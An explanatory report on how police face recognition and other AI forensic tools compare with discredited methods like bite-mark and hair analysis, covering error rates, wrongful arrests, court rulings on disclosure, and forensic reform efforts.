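British police are using image software whose makers tested it on photographs but not in the field. Mustafa and Husain (2026) describe the software, KnifeHunter, in *From Weapons to Events*. They built it with a British police service. An officer uploads a picture of a seized knife, and the software ranks the most similar products in a catalog of 543 types. Its report also indicates whether the knife could be an offensive weapon under British law. Forces across the country have used it, including in two rounds of a national campaign against knife crime.

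Mustafa and Husain scored KnifeHunter on how high it ranked the correct pictures, with 100 for a perfect ranking. With about 125,000 other images added to the catalog, it scored 85.7 on moderately difficult photographs and 63.4 on hard ones, many of which came from investigations. These scores do not show how often the top result is right. The researchers did not test knives missing from the catalog, for which every result would be wrong, as in a face search for someone who is not in the gallery. They also say that nobody has measured KnifeHunter's accuracy in the field. An analyst can at least compare the suggested product with the knife itself.

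The same researchers tested AI systems, not yet used by police, that describe what happens in body-camera video. On 27 public recordings, 13.6 percent of the events that the best system reported had no support in the footage, and it attributed 27.7 percent of the spoken lines to the wrong kind of speaker, such as an officer instead of a member of the public. Its results were worst when people were shouting. Two American police departments already use software that analyzes body-camera audio, and their routine use of it began before anyone had assessed its accuracy.

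## How closely does face recognition resemble the discredited methods?

Face recognition resembles bite-mark and hair comparison more in how police use it than in how the software works. Independent laboratories have measured how often the software is wrong, which nobody did for the older methods before courts accepted them. But a police search also depends on people who prepare the picture, choose a face from the results and decide what to do with the name. Their work is much like that of the dentists and hair examiners who used the older methods.

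### The case for the comparison

In the Center on Privacy & Technology's 2022 study of American police searches, Clare Garvie, of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, concluded that face recognition, as police use it, is "likely an unreliable source of identity evidence." She also warned of a "narrow and closing window" in which to avoid "the mistakes of previous forensic disciplines." Gizmodo Australia quoted her as saying that police had used it for more than 20 years "based on the assumption that it is a reliable ..."

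The Innocence Project, which has freed people convicted partly on bite-mark and hair evidence, makes the same comparison. Jeng (2024), in *Wrongful Convictions Revealed the Dangers of Trusting Unvalidated Science*, writes that AI surveillance tools lack independent verification, testing and error rates. About half of the organization's victories involved flawed forensic science, and its staff expect AI to repeat the pattern. Mitha Nandagopalan, one of its lawyers, warned that human decisions "can end up being a rubber stamp for flawed technology."

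There is good evidence that police took some sellers' claims on trust. Garvie's earlier study, *Flawed Face Data* (2019), reports that the software company Cognitec advertised its product for identifying people from sketches. When researchers searched 10,000 images with a Cognitec program in 2013, the right person was among the top 200 candidates for only 4 to 7 percent of sketches. Picking 200 images at random would have found the right person 2 percent of the time. New York detectives tried searching with sketches and concluded that it does not work, but at least half a dozen other departments allowed or encouraged it.

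Some police work also looked more scientific than it was. In one New York search, detectives covered a suspect's open mouth with a model's lips, taken from a picture they found through Google. In another, they merged photographs of two people into one face. The software scored the invented parts of these faces along with the real ones. Garvie points out that a fingerprint examiner who drew in missing ridges would cause a scandal. The NYPD's current policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), allows only cropping, rotation and brightness correction.

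Face recognition most closely resembles hair comparison in its use of human reviewers. New York's investigators compare eyes, ears, noses, hairlines and scars, and FBI examiners have compared faces in much the same way since at least the 1950s. The Intercept's *How a Facial Recognition Mismatch Can Ruin Your Life* describes an FBI examiner who, working without software, compared stills from a 2014 bank robbery with pictures of a Denver man, Steve Talley. According to the article, the examiner found similar chins, jaws, ears and moles, and mistakenly wrote that the robber "appears to be Talley."

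According to an FBI training slide, "Lack of statistics means: conclusions are ultimately opinion-based." Nobody knows how many men share a given jaw shape, and hair comparison had the same problem. In 2008 the FBI recommended research into how common facial features are, but by 2016 such efforts had not produced usable figures.

### Software that improves

Jeng's complaint about missing error rates applies to gunshot detection but not to face recognition software. NIST measures the software's error rates, which have fallen quickly. Bite-mark comparison never improved like this. The ABFO changed what its dentists could claim, but no study has shown that they became better at identifying the biter.

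Testing probably contributed to the improvement. Brendan Klare, the company scientist who disputes the size of the racial gaps NIST reported, told the Federation of American Scientists that NIST's tests had helped his company find and reduce such gaps. Forensic dentists rarely got that kind of feedback.

The software's measured accuracy is still not the accuracy of the whole search. In an affidavit for a criminal case, Garvie wrote that each search involves several machine and human decisions, and that the results may "vary widely" depending on those choices. NIST controls most of those choices in its tests. It does not use the companies' own galleries, so its results cannot reveal errors caused by searching billions of pictures collected online. It also does not test how results change when a detective edits a photo, for example by pasting in a mouth.

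More accurate software can produce more mistakes in total because, as the Federation points out, agencies use it more widely. If the error rate halves while the number of searches triples, police will receive 50 percent more wrong names.

### "Only a lead"

Police answer that dentists told juries who had left a bite mark, while a face search only suggests where to look. New York's policy says that nobody "has ever been arrested solely" on the results. The trade press tends to agree, and to blame careless officers. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) blames police who treat candidate matches as probable cause instead of as leads that need independent investigation. One commentator whom the Federation quotes thinks a simple rule requiring additional confirmation "would probably do the trick."

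The difference is important. The known victims of face searches have mostly lost days or months, though Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail, while bite-mark testimony sent people to prison for decades. But the word "solely" lets police discount cases in which a face search contributed to a wrongful arrest. New York police jailed Trevis Williams for two days after a search and a lineup, although his phone's location put him miles from the crime (Cranmore, 2025, *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*). The department's claim still holds in his case only because the crime victim had also picked his photograph.

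Police confirmed other matches with even weaker evidence. *Flawed Face Data* describes New York officers who texted a witness one photograph, asked "Is this the guy…?" and made an arrest based on the answer. In Washington, D.C., an officer showed a witness a single photograph and supported the warrant application with a social media post about a possible birthday.

A leads-only policy cannot protect anyone if the officer ignores it and the judge doesn't find out. Florence, Kentucky, had such a policy when one of its detectives, Ryan Kilmer, sought the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. ID Tech reports that the federal judge who let the lawsuit proceed saw "good reason" to think Kilmer would not have gotten a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

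Critics have also overstated how face recognition is used at trial. Chris Fabricant told Sanford in 2024 that technology meant for investigation was "now being proffered at trial as direct evidence of guilt," but Sanford's article names no trial in which prosecutors used a face match that way. According to the National Academies' handbook for federal judges, courts had not yet admitted a face match as identification evidence. There is pressure to go further, though. In 2018 an FBI official said he was "pretty confident" that the bureau would treat face recognition as a positive identification within two or three years.

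### The missing denominator

Supporters of face recognition also point out that few of its mistakes are known. New York police arrested 2,878 people after face searches between October 2011 and April 2017. Department records that Garvie cites list 3,817 possible matches in that period and only 5 misidentifications. That gives an error rate of about 0.13 percent, which would be excellent for almost any forensic method.

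However, the 5 are only the mistakes the department recorded. In its records, all 2,878 arrests count as identifications, but an arrest shows only that police thought they had the right person, and the match had helped persuade them. Convictions would be somewhat better evidence, but an innocent defendant who has spent months in jail may plead guilty to get out.

The error rate also depends on what we divide by. In 2018 the department received 7,024 search requests, found 1,851 possible matches and made 998 arrests, according to figures from its commissioner that ID Tech reported. If, hypothetically, ten of those arrests were wrong, the error rate would be 0.14 percent of requests, 0.5 percent of matches or 1 percent of arrests. Dividing by requests makes the process look safest, but almost three-quarters of the requests produced no match and so could not have led to a wrongful arrest. Someone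 deciding how far to trust an arrest that began with a search needs to know what share of such arrests were wrong.

To calculate that share, an agency would need a complete list of arrests that followed a search, including cases prosecutors later dropped. It would then have to investigate a random sample using evidence that the match could not have influenced, such as DNA, fingerprints or phone records. If investigators could reach a conclusion on even 300 arrests and found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 1 percent.

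Without such a sample, we can learn very little from a small number of known mistakes. The first documented case, Robert Williams's arrest, became public in June 2020. By then the Pinellas County system had been running for 19 years, and police had also arrested Nijeer Parks and Michael Oliver, whose cases were not yet public. If 1 percent of New York's 2,878 arrests were wrong, police there arrested about 29 innocent people, almost twice the 15 cases that the ACLU knows of nationwide. No published evidence confirms or rules out that many wrongful arrests.

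The known cases are also unusual, because most came to light when the person could prove being somewhere else or looked obviously different from the culprit. An innocent man who was home alone, and whose height and lack of tattoos match the culprit's, is much less likely to get his case dropped. Even when a defense succeeds, the mistake can disappear from official records. After Jacksonville's sheriff's office wrongly arrested the father whom Payne calls "Nick," a judge ordered the record expunged. This is fair to him, but a researcher counting arrests from official files might miss his.

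Such a count can quickly go out of date. The NYPD says on its undated question-and-answer page, *Facial Recognition*, that it "knows of no case" in the city of a false arrest based on a match. That may have been true when the department wrote it, but it is hard to defend after the arrest of Trevis Williams.

### Are eyewitnesses any better?

James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, argued that face recognition could reduce mistaken identifications, which played a part in 71 percent of the wrongful convictions the Innocence Project had documented. Witnesses do make serious mistakes without software. In the Talley case, three acquaintances called the police about the September robbery. His estranged ex-wife looked at pictures from that robbery and an earlier one and said, "That is my ex-husband." But his employer's recordings showed that he was at his desk, trying to sell mutual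 funds, during the earlier robbery.

But the 71 percent figure is a share of known wrongful convictions. It does not measure how often witnesses are wrong, so this argument also lacks a denominator. A fair comparison would need the rate of wrongful arrests in cases that began with a face search and in similar cases that began with a witness or a tip.

Police also rarely use the software in place of a witness. They usually put the person it matched in a lineup, where a lookalike can mislead a witness. Robert Williams's case had no eyewitness. The Federation reports that police showed the surveillance video to an employee of the store's insurance company, who picked Williams from a set of photographs. The employee had only the poor video that the software had already matched to the wrong man.

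### The methods side by side

In 2009 the National Academies wrote that DNA could link evidence to one person reliably enough for criminal justice. The table separates face recognition software from the police search that uses it, because researchers know much more about the software.

| Method | Premise tested? | Error rate known? | Who tested it | How errors came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
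| Bite marks | Mostly after courts had admitted it, and the evidence did not support it | No; small studies suggest more than 1 wrong match in 10 | A few dentists | DNA tests, often decades later |
| Hair | Partly, in small studies | No; DNA contradicted 9 of 80 matches in one sample | Hair examiners and the FBI | DNA tests, often decades later |
| Face recognition software | Yes, repeatedly | Yes, for good photographs | NIST and the National Physical Laboratory | Laboratory tests |
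| Police face search as a whole | Only in parts | No | Psychologists, in simulated searches | Alibis, phone and bank records, visible differences |
| DNA from one person | Yes, within several years of first use | Yes for chance matches, less so for laboratory mistakes | Geneticists and laboratories | Opposing experts, then routine testing |

### What is harder to oversee

Face recognition software changes much faster than a dentist's technique. New York's police say they update their algorithms periodically, based on NIST's latest evaluations. The updates should improve accuracy, but an error rate or threshold measured on one version may be wrong for the next. A defendant who wants to repeat a search from five years ago may find that the police have replaced the software and added many photographs to the gallery.

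A flaw in one system can also affect many agencies at once. A dentist such as Michael West can examine only a limited number of wounds, but hundreds of departments have used the Pinellas County system, and the ACLU of Florida links at least two wrongful arrests to it. The FBI spread its flawed practices to other laboratories, but it took 25 years of training courses to reach several hundred examiners.

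A face search may also leave the defense with no analyst to cross-examine. Dentists and hair examiners had to testify, and the FBI could review hair cases years later because court reporters had transcribed the testimony. If prosecutors use only the lineup at trial, the face recognition analyst never testifies. Some defendants have not known that police ran a search, according to the AI Incident Database. DNA testing will rarely clear people who are wrongly accused, since many of these cases are thefts and frauds in which the culprit left no blood or saliva.

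### What is easier

Face recognition software has one major advantage over a dentist comparing bite marks, because anyone with access can run the same search again. Given the same version, picture, gallery and settings, it should return essentially the same candidates, while dentists have contradicted their own earlier opinions. An expert could also repeat the search with the unedited picture, or remove the suspect's photograph to see who else would have come up, whereas a dentist who has seen the suspect's teeth cannot repeat the comparison without that knowledge.

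Agencies can also log every search, which nobody did for bite-mark opinions. New York's policy requires a case or complaint number with each request. When supervisors approve a possible match, investigators file a report with the probe image and a warning that the match is not grounds for arrest. The policy does not list the other candidates among the report's contents, though a defense lawyer would want to see them. In Detroit, the police oversight board reported that officers ran only nine searches in 2025 and that one produced a lead, according to Biometric Update. The board could investigate every search at that volume.

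Because computers do the comparing, a police department could also check thousands of old cases at once. New York could run the pictures behind its 2,878 early arrests through current software and reexamine any case in which someone else now scored much higher than the person arrested. The results would not prove anyone innocent, and the new software would repeat some of the old mistakes. But they would help reviewers decide which cases to look at first, whereas the FBI's hair reviewers had to read the transcripts one by one. This would work only where police had kept the pictures and the outcomes, and Garvie found that many agencies do not closely track how often officers search or whether the searches lead to arrests.

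## Why did courts not stop unvalidated methods?

Judges rarely make prosecutors prove that a forensic method works. A defendant usually has to raise the question, which takes money, an expert and a willingness to go to trial. Once one court has admitted a method, later judges tend to treat the matter as settled. Police face recognition searches don't get even this limited scrutiny, because prosecutors show the jury a witness who picked out the defendant and don't mention the search that led police to him.

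### Earlier rulings in place of data

Courts follow their earlier decisions so that similar cases end the same way. This is sensible for questions of law, but whether a method works is a question of fact, and new research can change the answer. The chain of bite-mark rulings from *Marx* to the 2022 decision against Charles McCrory added no data, and the McCrory decision came six years after PCAST had dismissed the method.

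Judges also examine new methods more closely than old ones. In *State v. Ghigliotty*, which a New Jersey appeals court decided in 2020, a firearms examiner had compared bullets with the help of new software. Prosecutors argued that the software needed no reliability hearing because the examiner had reached his final opinion with an ordinary comparison microscope. The court required a hearing because he had admitted that he could not reach a conclusion until he used the software. But the prosecutors assumed that the microscope method was sound, and PCAST had concluded four years earlier that firearms comparison fell short of foundational validity.

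Courts sometimes re-examine an old method. On June 29, 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a hearing on whether the fingerprint evidence in a burglary trial met the state's admissibility standard, though it left the conviction in place (Mealey's, *Hearing On Admissibility Of Fingerprint Evidence Ordered By N.J. Supreme Court*, 2026). The evidence will probably meet it, because researchers have measured how often fingerprint examiners are wrong. But American appeals courts have approved fingerprint evidence since 1911, about a century before anyone had good figures on those errors.

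Judges who asked whether a method was accepted often heard from the people who practiced it, such as forensic dentists. *Daubert* should have fixed this, but judges can still admit a method without an error rate because it is widely used and has published standards. In 1999, the Supreme Court held in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* that judges must also check experts who rely on experience, so at least in federal court, a dentist can no longer avoid scrutiny by calling bite-mark comparison simple matching.

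### How often challenges succeed

The law professor Michael Risinger counted how such challenges fared on appeal in the first six years after *Daubert*. Criminal defendants challenged the government's experts in 67 cases, and prosecutors won 61. A court plainly excluded the testimony in only one of the other six. Criminal defendants who appealed the exclusion of their own experts lost 44 times out of 54. In civil suits, by contrast, defendants won most of their challenges to plaintiffs' experts.

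These figures are old, and some of the government's experts were surely right. Appeals courts reverse a trial judge's ruling on experts only for a serious misjudgment. But the legal test is the same in civil and criminal cases, so a gap that wide suggests judges applied it more strictly to people suing companies than to prosecutors.

Money probably explains part of the gap, since a company facing a large claim can hire its own scientists. Anthony Ray Hinton, whom Alabama charged with two murders in 1985, could not. The state's case depended on a claimed match between the bullets and his mother's revolver. The judge approved $1,000 for a defense expert, wrongly believing that the law allowed no more, and Hinton's lawyer did not check. The lawyer hired the only person he could find at that price, a man he thought unqualified, who had one eye and trouble using the microscope. The jury convicted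 Hinton, and he spent nearly 30 years on death row.

In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Hinton's lawyer had fallen short of the constitutional standard because he did not know the funding law, and the state dropped the charges a year later. The justices ruled only on the lawyer's performance, so the decision did not help other defendants challenge bullet comparison itself.

Hinton had an expert, but many defendants did not. Brandon Garrett and Peter Neufeld studied the trials of 137 people whom DNA later cleared and found that defense lawyers seldom challenged invalid forensic testimony or called their own experts.

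### Pleas and deadlines

More than nine in ten American convictions come from guilty pleas. A defendant who pleads guilty normally gives up the chance to contest the evidence, so no judge rules on the method and the next defendant has no ruling to cite. Defendants with a strong challenge to a method may also get a better plea offer, because prosecutors would rather lose one conviction than have a court exclude a method they use every week. This is hard to prove because plea negotiations leave few records.

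Since 1996, federal law has generally given state prisoners one year after their direct appeals end to ask a federal court for relief. New evidence can restart that period, but only if the prisoner could not have found it earlier with reasonable effort. The federal judge must also defer to the state court's decision unless it was unreasonable.

Legislators set these limits because witnesses die and a retrial after 30 years may be less accurate than the original trial. But the limits work badly for forensic science, because research on a method often appears decades after courts admit it. A defendant who objected to bite-mark evidence in 1985 had few studies to cite. If he objects now, the state can answer that critics have attacked the technique since the 1960s and that he should have objected sooner. McCrory won in federal court 41 years after his conviction, and some states have passed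 laws that let courts reopen such cases.

### The search the jury never hears about

The explanations based on deadlines, funding and precedent apply only when someone offers the method as evidence, which prosecutors normally don't do with face recognition. One example is the case of Francisco Arteaga, whom New York police picked out after New Jersey's analysts found no match. Most of the details come from the New Jersey Appellate Division's decision in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023).

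Prosecutors planned to rely on two store employees, who had each chosen Arteaga's picture from a set of six. One had not been there during the robbery but thought she recognized the man on the video from an earlier visit. When Arteaga's lawyers learned of the face search, they asked for 13 items, including the software's name and version, its source code, its error rates, every edited copy of the probe image, and the analyst's qualifications. Prosecutors handed over two: the matched photograph with its score, and the first ten candidates for each image.

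In May 2022 the trial judge refused to order the rest. She reasoned that the software had produced "nothing more than a photograph that resembles" the robber, and that the witnesses had given police grounds for an arrest. She saw no need for a reliability hearing because the state would not present the software to the jury. Each step follows from ordinary rules of evidence, but together they let police find a suspect with a method nobody has shown to be reliable, without prosecutors ever having to defend it.

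The appeals court reversed her on June 7, 2023. It noted that if the software had selected the wrong man, the set of photographs "would leave the witness with no actual perpetrator to choose." The search therefore affected the reliability of the witnesses, even though only the witnesses would testify. The court also rejected the argument that the records belonged to another state's police. New York's analysts had worked on the case at New Jersey's request and had already supplied two of the items, so the court treated them as part of the prosecution team.

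But the court allowed the identifications as evidence. Under New Jersey law, a judge asks whether police pressured the witness or made the suspect stand out from the other photographs. Why police suspected him is not relevant. This test was designed for suspects found through tips and hunches. It misses the main danger of a face search, which is that the software picks people because they look like the culprit. Arteaga could tell the jury about this problem but could not use it to exclude the identifications.

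He never got the chance, because he pleaded guilty after prosecutors said they could not supply the New York records. Prosecutors had argued in the appeals court only that he should subpoena the records himself. He was out of jail that November, according to the New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024). He said he had given up the fight for his children's sake.

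The ruling helped some other people. A stranger in a courthouse holding cell hugged Arteaga and said he was going home because of it. But Tamar Lerer, who runs the forensic science unit of the state's public defender, told the New Jersey Monitor that prosecutors were still not handing over the material and were telling defense lawyers to subpoena it.

### What New Jersey's highest court required

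Three years later the New Jersey Supreme Court took up the same question in a murder case. Ahmad McPherson was shot in Jersey City in June 2021. An informant who had not seen the shooting recognized a man in street camera footage recorded two blocks away. He knew the man as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram name. An officer ran the profile picture through a facial recognition search and reported "a positive match" for Tybear Miles.

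The results were less clear than the officer's report suggested. Prosecutors eventually produced two lists of ten candidates. Five different photographs of Miles filled the first five places on one list, but he was eighth on the other. The state police had no record of a request in the case. Miles's sister and his former girlfriend recognized him in footage from about 90 minutes before the shooting, but no witness identified him as the killer. Prosecutors said that the informant's tip would have led police to him without the software, which may be true.

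In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that the state must disclose which face recognition tools it used and how it used them. This covers the software's maker and version, its published performance, the probe image and any edited copies, and the analyst's report and training. The court refused to turn Arteaga's 13 items into a checklist for every case, but said this basic information would usually be "the minimum necessary" for a fair trial. The state's attorney general opposed wider disclosure but had conceded that it was prudent to reveal which image police searched and what matches they found.

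This is a good rule, and it gives the defense most of what it would need to repeat a search. But it binds only New Jersey's courts, and the justices left the penalty for ignoring it to each trial judge. A defendant also has to know that police ran a search before asking about it. Prosecutors can disclose only the error rates that exist, and for most police searches those will be NIST's figures for good photographs, because the police agency has never measured its own.

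### Trade secrets

For source code, the justices instead used a test from *Pickett*, the 2021 decision that opened the code of the DNA program TrueAllele to defense experts. The company or the state must first show good reason to keep the information confidential. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (including any expert support), how specific it is, and whether a protective order could keep the code from competitors.

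Arteaga had met that test with a detailed statement from an expert. Miles had none, and his lawyer told the justices, "I don't know how helpful it will be in my case." The court therefore reversed the order to disclose the code, but left him free to ask again. The ruling is reasonable on that record, but it means that a defendant may have to pay an expert to explain why he needs information about software he has not been allowed to examine.

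Police chiefs opposed disclosure more broadly. Their state association, NJSACOP (2025), objected that Miles wanted the code of a tool that prosecutors would not use at trial and that had "played only a minimal role." Vendors worry that disclosure would help competitors, and some require police to sign nondisclosure agreements. Courts elsewhere have sided with the companies. In 2015, for example, a California appeals court overturned an order to disclose TrueAllele's code.

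The law professor Rebecca Wexler has argued that trade secrets deserve no special protection in criminal cases, since companies that sue each other routinely exchange confidential material under protective orders. A public defender seems no less trustworthy with such material than a competitor in a patent suit. Still, most defendants in face recognition cases probably need the source code less than they need the probe image, the software version and permission to run tests.

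### Warrants and lawsuits

A judge can also reject a bad facial recognition match earlier, when police apply for a warrant, but only if they say they used the technology. In an Ohio case, police sent surveillance video of a suspect to a regional intelligence center, which ran it through Clearview AI and came up with a man named Tolbert. Police searched his apartment and found a gun. According to NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a summary of the defense lawyers' brief on appeal, the detective had been warned that the result was only a lead. He then told the judge that police had "received an identification" from the center, although the Clearview search had produced "multiple photos of multiple people."

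In January 2025 an Ohio judge ruled that police had lacked probable cause because they had relied heavily on Clearview without disclosing it, The Record reported. The case was still on appeal when the defense filed its brief in April 2026.

Excluding evidence helps defendants only when police have found evidence against them. An innocent person whose charges are dropped has nothing to exclude and can only sue afterward, as Alain Vizcay Osorio did in Kentucky. Police in Florence arrested him in 2024 over a fraudulent check, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution, alleging that Kilmer had relied only on a face match.

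Kilmer asked the federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. ID Tech reported that Judge S. Chad Meredith refused on November 6, 2026. The judge ruled that an AI's uncorroborated conclusion cannot justify an arrest and that immunity did not protect Kilmer at this stage.

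The court's decision to deny the officer immunity may matter more than its rule about AI. Few courts have ruled on arrests that followed a face search. If officers could claim immunity because no earlier case had warned them, the first people to sue would lose.

The decision has limits, however. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. One trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and officials can usually appeal a denial of immunity without waiting for a trial. Much also depends on what counts as "uncorroborated." In most of the known wrongful arrests, police had a witness who picked the same lookalike as the software. Many judges would call that corroboration, and nothing in the reported ruling contradicts that.

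### Two federal rules

Federal rulemakers tried to make judges stricter by amending Rule 702 in 2023. The amendment was aimed at judges who had been leaving doubts about an expert's data or reasoning for the jury to weigh, which the drafting committee said was wrong. In its notes, the committee singled out forensic testimony, saying that experts who use subjective methods should not claim to be 100 percent certain and that judges should receive an estimate of the error rate where possible.

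The amendment gives defense lawyers a better argument, but it did not change what counts as reliable. A judge who accepts decades of earlier rulings as proof that a method is reliable can still find that it more likely than not works. The amendment also applies only in federal courts, while states prosecute most crimes.

A proposed Rule 707 would require machine output presented without an expert to meet the same reliability standards as an expert's opinion. Today a party might present a program's conclusion through a witness who knows nothing about how the program works, and so avoid the scrutiny a human expert would face under Rule 702. The proposed rule would exempt "simple scientific instruments," such as thermometers.

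Supporters say that a conclusion should not escape scrutiny just because it came from software. The Justice Department voted against the proposal in the drafting committee, and opponents argue that existing rules already let judges exclude unreliable machine evidence. Some critics fear that the rule would instead encourage lawyers to offer AI output without an expert, leaving the other side with nobody to cross-examine. The exemption is also vague. For example, a breath-alcohol machine looks simple but runs on software, so it is unclear whether it would be exempt.

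The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. A proposed rule also needs approval from the federal judiciary's governing body and the Supreme Court, and Congress then has time to object, so this one could not take effect before December 2027.

Even if it took effect, Rule 707 would rarely affect face searches. It would apply if prosecutors showed a jury the match itself, and the judge would then have to ask how often the system is wrong on pictures like the one police used. Prosecutors can avoid that question by having an eyewitness identify the defendant instead.

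## Which forensic reforms followed, and did they work?

Judges seldom made laboratories test their methods, so scientists took the problem to Congress and the Justice Department. They mostly got advisory bodies, which the department could ignore, and it closed one of them. The reforms that have lasted best were backed by legal power over laboratories or by funding that Congress kept renewing.

### The agency Congress never created

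In 2005 Congress authorized a study of forensic science because many analyses covered the needs of DNA laboratories and almost none covered those of other forensic laboratories. A committee of scientists, statisticians and lawyers published the resulting National Academy of Sciences report, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, in 2009. The report found weaknesses in how practitioners validated their methods, trained examiners and reported results.

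The committee's main proposal was a new federal agency, the National Institute of Forensic Science. Congress never passed a law to create it, according to *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023). An independent agency would have made someone outside law enforcement responsible for checking whether a method worked before prosecutors used it.

The committee also wanted public laboratories to be independent of police departments and prosecutors' offices, so that they could set their own budgets and avoid pressure from people with a different mission, according to Lab Manager's *Badly Fragmented Forensic Science System Needs Overhaul*. Houston did this after a scandal at its old laboratory. Its new laboratory, the Houston Forensic Science Center, also tests its examiners blind by mixing fake evidence with known answers into their ordinary work. This avoids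 a basic weakness of most validation studies, whose examiners know they are being tested.

Blind testing is clearly possible, though many practitioners had called it impractical or impossible. Peter Stout, who runs the Houston laboratory, says that one difficulty is making the fake evidence as decayed and dirty as real evidence often is. His laboratory is one of the largest in the country, and a small one would find blind testing harder.

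The committee offered no opinion on past convictions, so nobody had a duty to review old cases. The FBI agreed to review its testimony on hair evidence only in 2012, after three exonerations.

### The National Commission on Forensic Science

In 2013 the Justice Department and NIST set up the National Commission on Forensic Science instead of an agency. Its 40 members included judges, scientists, police, prosecutors, defense lawyers and laboratory staff. It could only advise the attorney general, whose department prosecutes federal cases and includes the FBI Laboratory. In all, it adopted 20 recommendations to the attorney general and 23 statements of its views, according to its *Reflecting Back—Looking Toward the Future* (2017).

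The Justice Department accepted several of the recommendations. It adopted a code of professional responsibility for its laboratories and told its prosecutors to give defense lawyers more information about forensic evidence. In September 2016 Attorney General Loretta Lynch told examiners and prosecutors to stop using the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty" unless a judge or a law required it. This was worthwhile because the phrase sounds precise but means very little. However, an examiner can drop it and still not know how often the method is wrong.

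The department accepted other recommendations only in part. In 2015 the Commission asked that every forensic laboratory become accredited, meaning that an outside body checks its procedures. The department agreed for its own laboratories, except those that handle digital evidence. In January 2017 the Commission asked it to include those too. That proposal drew more than 90 public comments, more than any other the Commission adopted, and the department had not answered when the Commission compiled its closing report. Digital evidence includes pictures and video, so the exception covers the material used in face searches.

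The department had not answered five other recommendations by then. These included requiring its laboratories to take part in rigorous proficiency tests and having NIST evaluate whether forensic methods work. The department had agreed in 2014 to a survey of the country's forensic capabilities, but nobody had completed it, according to the National Commission on Forensic Science.

Attorney General Jeff Sessions ended the Commission on April 10, 2017. According to *Sessions says Justice Department will end forensic science commission* (Gurman, 2017), he promised an in-house adviser and an internal committee instead, and his department was also reconsidering a plan to check whether FBI experts in fields other than hair had overstated their evidence. The committee would include no independent scientists, according to *Department of Justice to End National Commission on Forensic Science* (Costakes,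 2017).

Six of the Commission's scientists had asked Sessions to renew it. The American Statistical Association's *Department of Justice Announces It Will Not Renew National Commission* (2017) noted that the country's main association of district attorneys applauded its end. The decision should not have surprised anyone, because the department had already renewed the Commission's two-year charter once, and according to *The Justice Department's Explanation for the End of the National Commission* (2017), everyone at the last meeting knew that it was never meant to be permanent. But the Commission's job included criticizing the department's laboratories, so it was a poor arrangement to let the department decide whether the Commission should continue.

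### The fight over the PCAST report

In 2016 PCAST went further than the Commission, recommending that the attorney general stop offering evidence from methods without foundational validity and that federal judges stop admitting it. Lynch announced that the department would not adopt the recommendations. According to Amie Ely, who ran an ethics center for state attorneys general, Lynch said that current legal standards rested on "sound science and sound legal reasoning."

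The National District Attorneys Association (2016) replied for prosecutors in a letter to President Obama. It first complained of bias, because PCAST wanted people with no stake in the result to run validation studies, yet PCAST's own co-chair, Eric Lander, sat on the board of the Innocence Project. This was a fair point, but anyone can check whether a study exists without trusting Lander, and the association could have answered him by producing one.

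The association also argued that feature comparison is "technical" knowledge, so *Daubert*'s demand for scientific validity does not apply to it. That is a serious legal argument, though the Supreme Court requires technical testimony to be reliable as well. But the legal classification does not affect whether an examiner is right that a bullet came from a particular gun.

The letter was weakest on past mistakes. It claimed there was no evidence that the scientific basis of these methods had caused wrongful convictions, seven months after Virginia declared Keith Harward innocent. It also called bite-mark comparison an important tool in child abuse cases, arguing that few people have access to the child and a dentist can often exclude all but one. That method works only if the exclusions are right, and in the Levon Brooks case Michael West had excluded the real killer.

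The Justice Department objected that PCAST had ignored "numerous published research studies" of the kind it required. When PCAST asked for these studies, 26 organizations and individuals responded, citing more than 400 papers, most of which PCAST had already read. In late December 2016, the department told PCAST that it had no additional studies to offer, according to PCAST's 2017 addendum.

Fingerprint specialists on NIST's standards committees had a better objection. They worried that black-box studies would use up money needed for research on turning human judgment into measurement. PCAST agreed about fingerprints, which had already passed the test, and said that an untested discipline could also replace its subjective method with an objective one.

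PCAST could not enforce its report, but it gave defense lawyers an argument that some judges accepted. *Federal Budget Cuts Leave Forensic Science Projects Unfinished, Student Researchers Defunded* (Ommen, VanderPlas and Pierson, 2024) credits PCAST and the National Academies with prompting courts to restrict what examiners may say, and mentions state courts in Illinois and Maryland that had limited or excluded firearms testimony because the error rates were uncertain. In 2016 PCAST had found only one well-designed firearms study, which estimated the false-match rate at about 1 in 66, and possibly as high as 1 in 46. Researchers at NIST and the research organization Noblis have since run a black-box study that includes bullets. The PCAST report had no effect on the Alabama court that ruled against Charles McCrory in 2022, so its influence has depended on the judge and the method.

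### What NIST can do

NIST does two kinds of forensic work that continued after the Commission ended. The first is OSAC, which keeps a registry of voluntary standards for laboratories and other forensic providers. By September 2026 the registry held 262 standards, and more than 290 providers had reported using some of them, according to NIST's *OSAC Standards Bulletin* (2026). Draft standards on facial identification were open for public comment that month.

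Standards make laboratories more consistent, and some, such as the one on contaminated DNA samples, prevent mistakes. But they don't show that a method works, and PCAST told forensic organizations that manuals and training could not replace testing.

NIST reorganized OSAC in October 2025. It closed the subcommittees on forensic dentistry, speaker recognition and fire investigation, according to NIST's *OSAC Redefines Structure, Authorities, and Processes for Greater Impact*. NIST gave efficiency as the reason, so the closures were not a judgment on bite-mark analysis. It also ended the task group on statistics but added a statistics expert to each main committee, which may work better because statisticians will now vote on the standards. A new committee will handle emerging technologies, which could include AI tools, though NIST had not yet chosen its topics.

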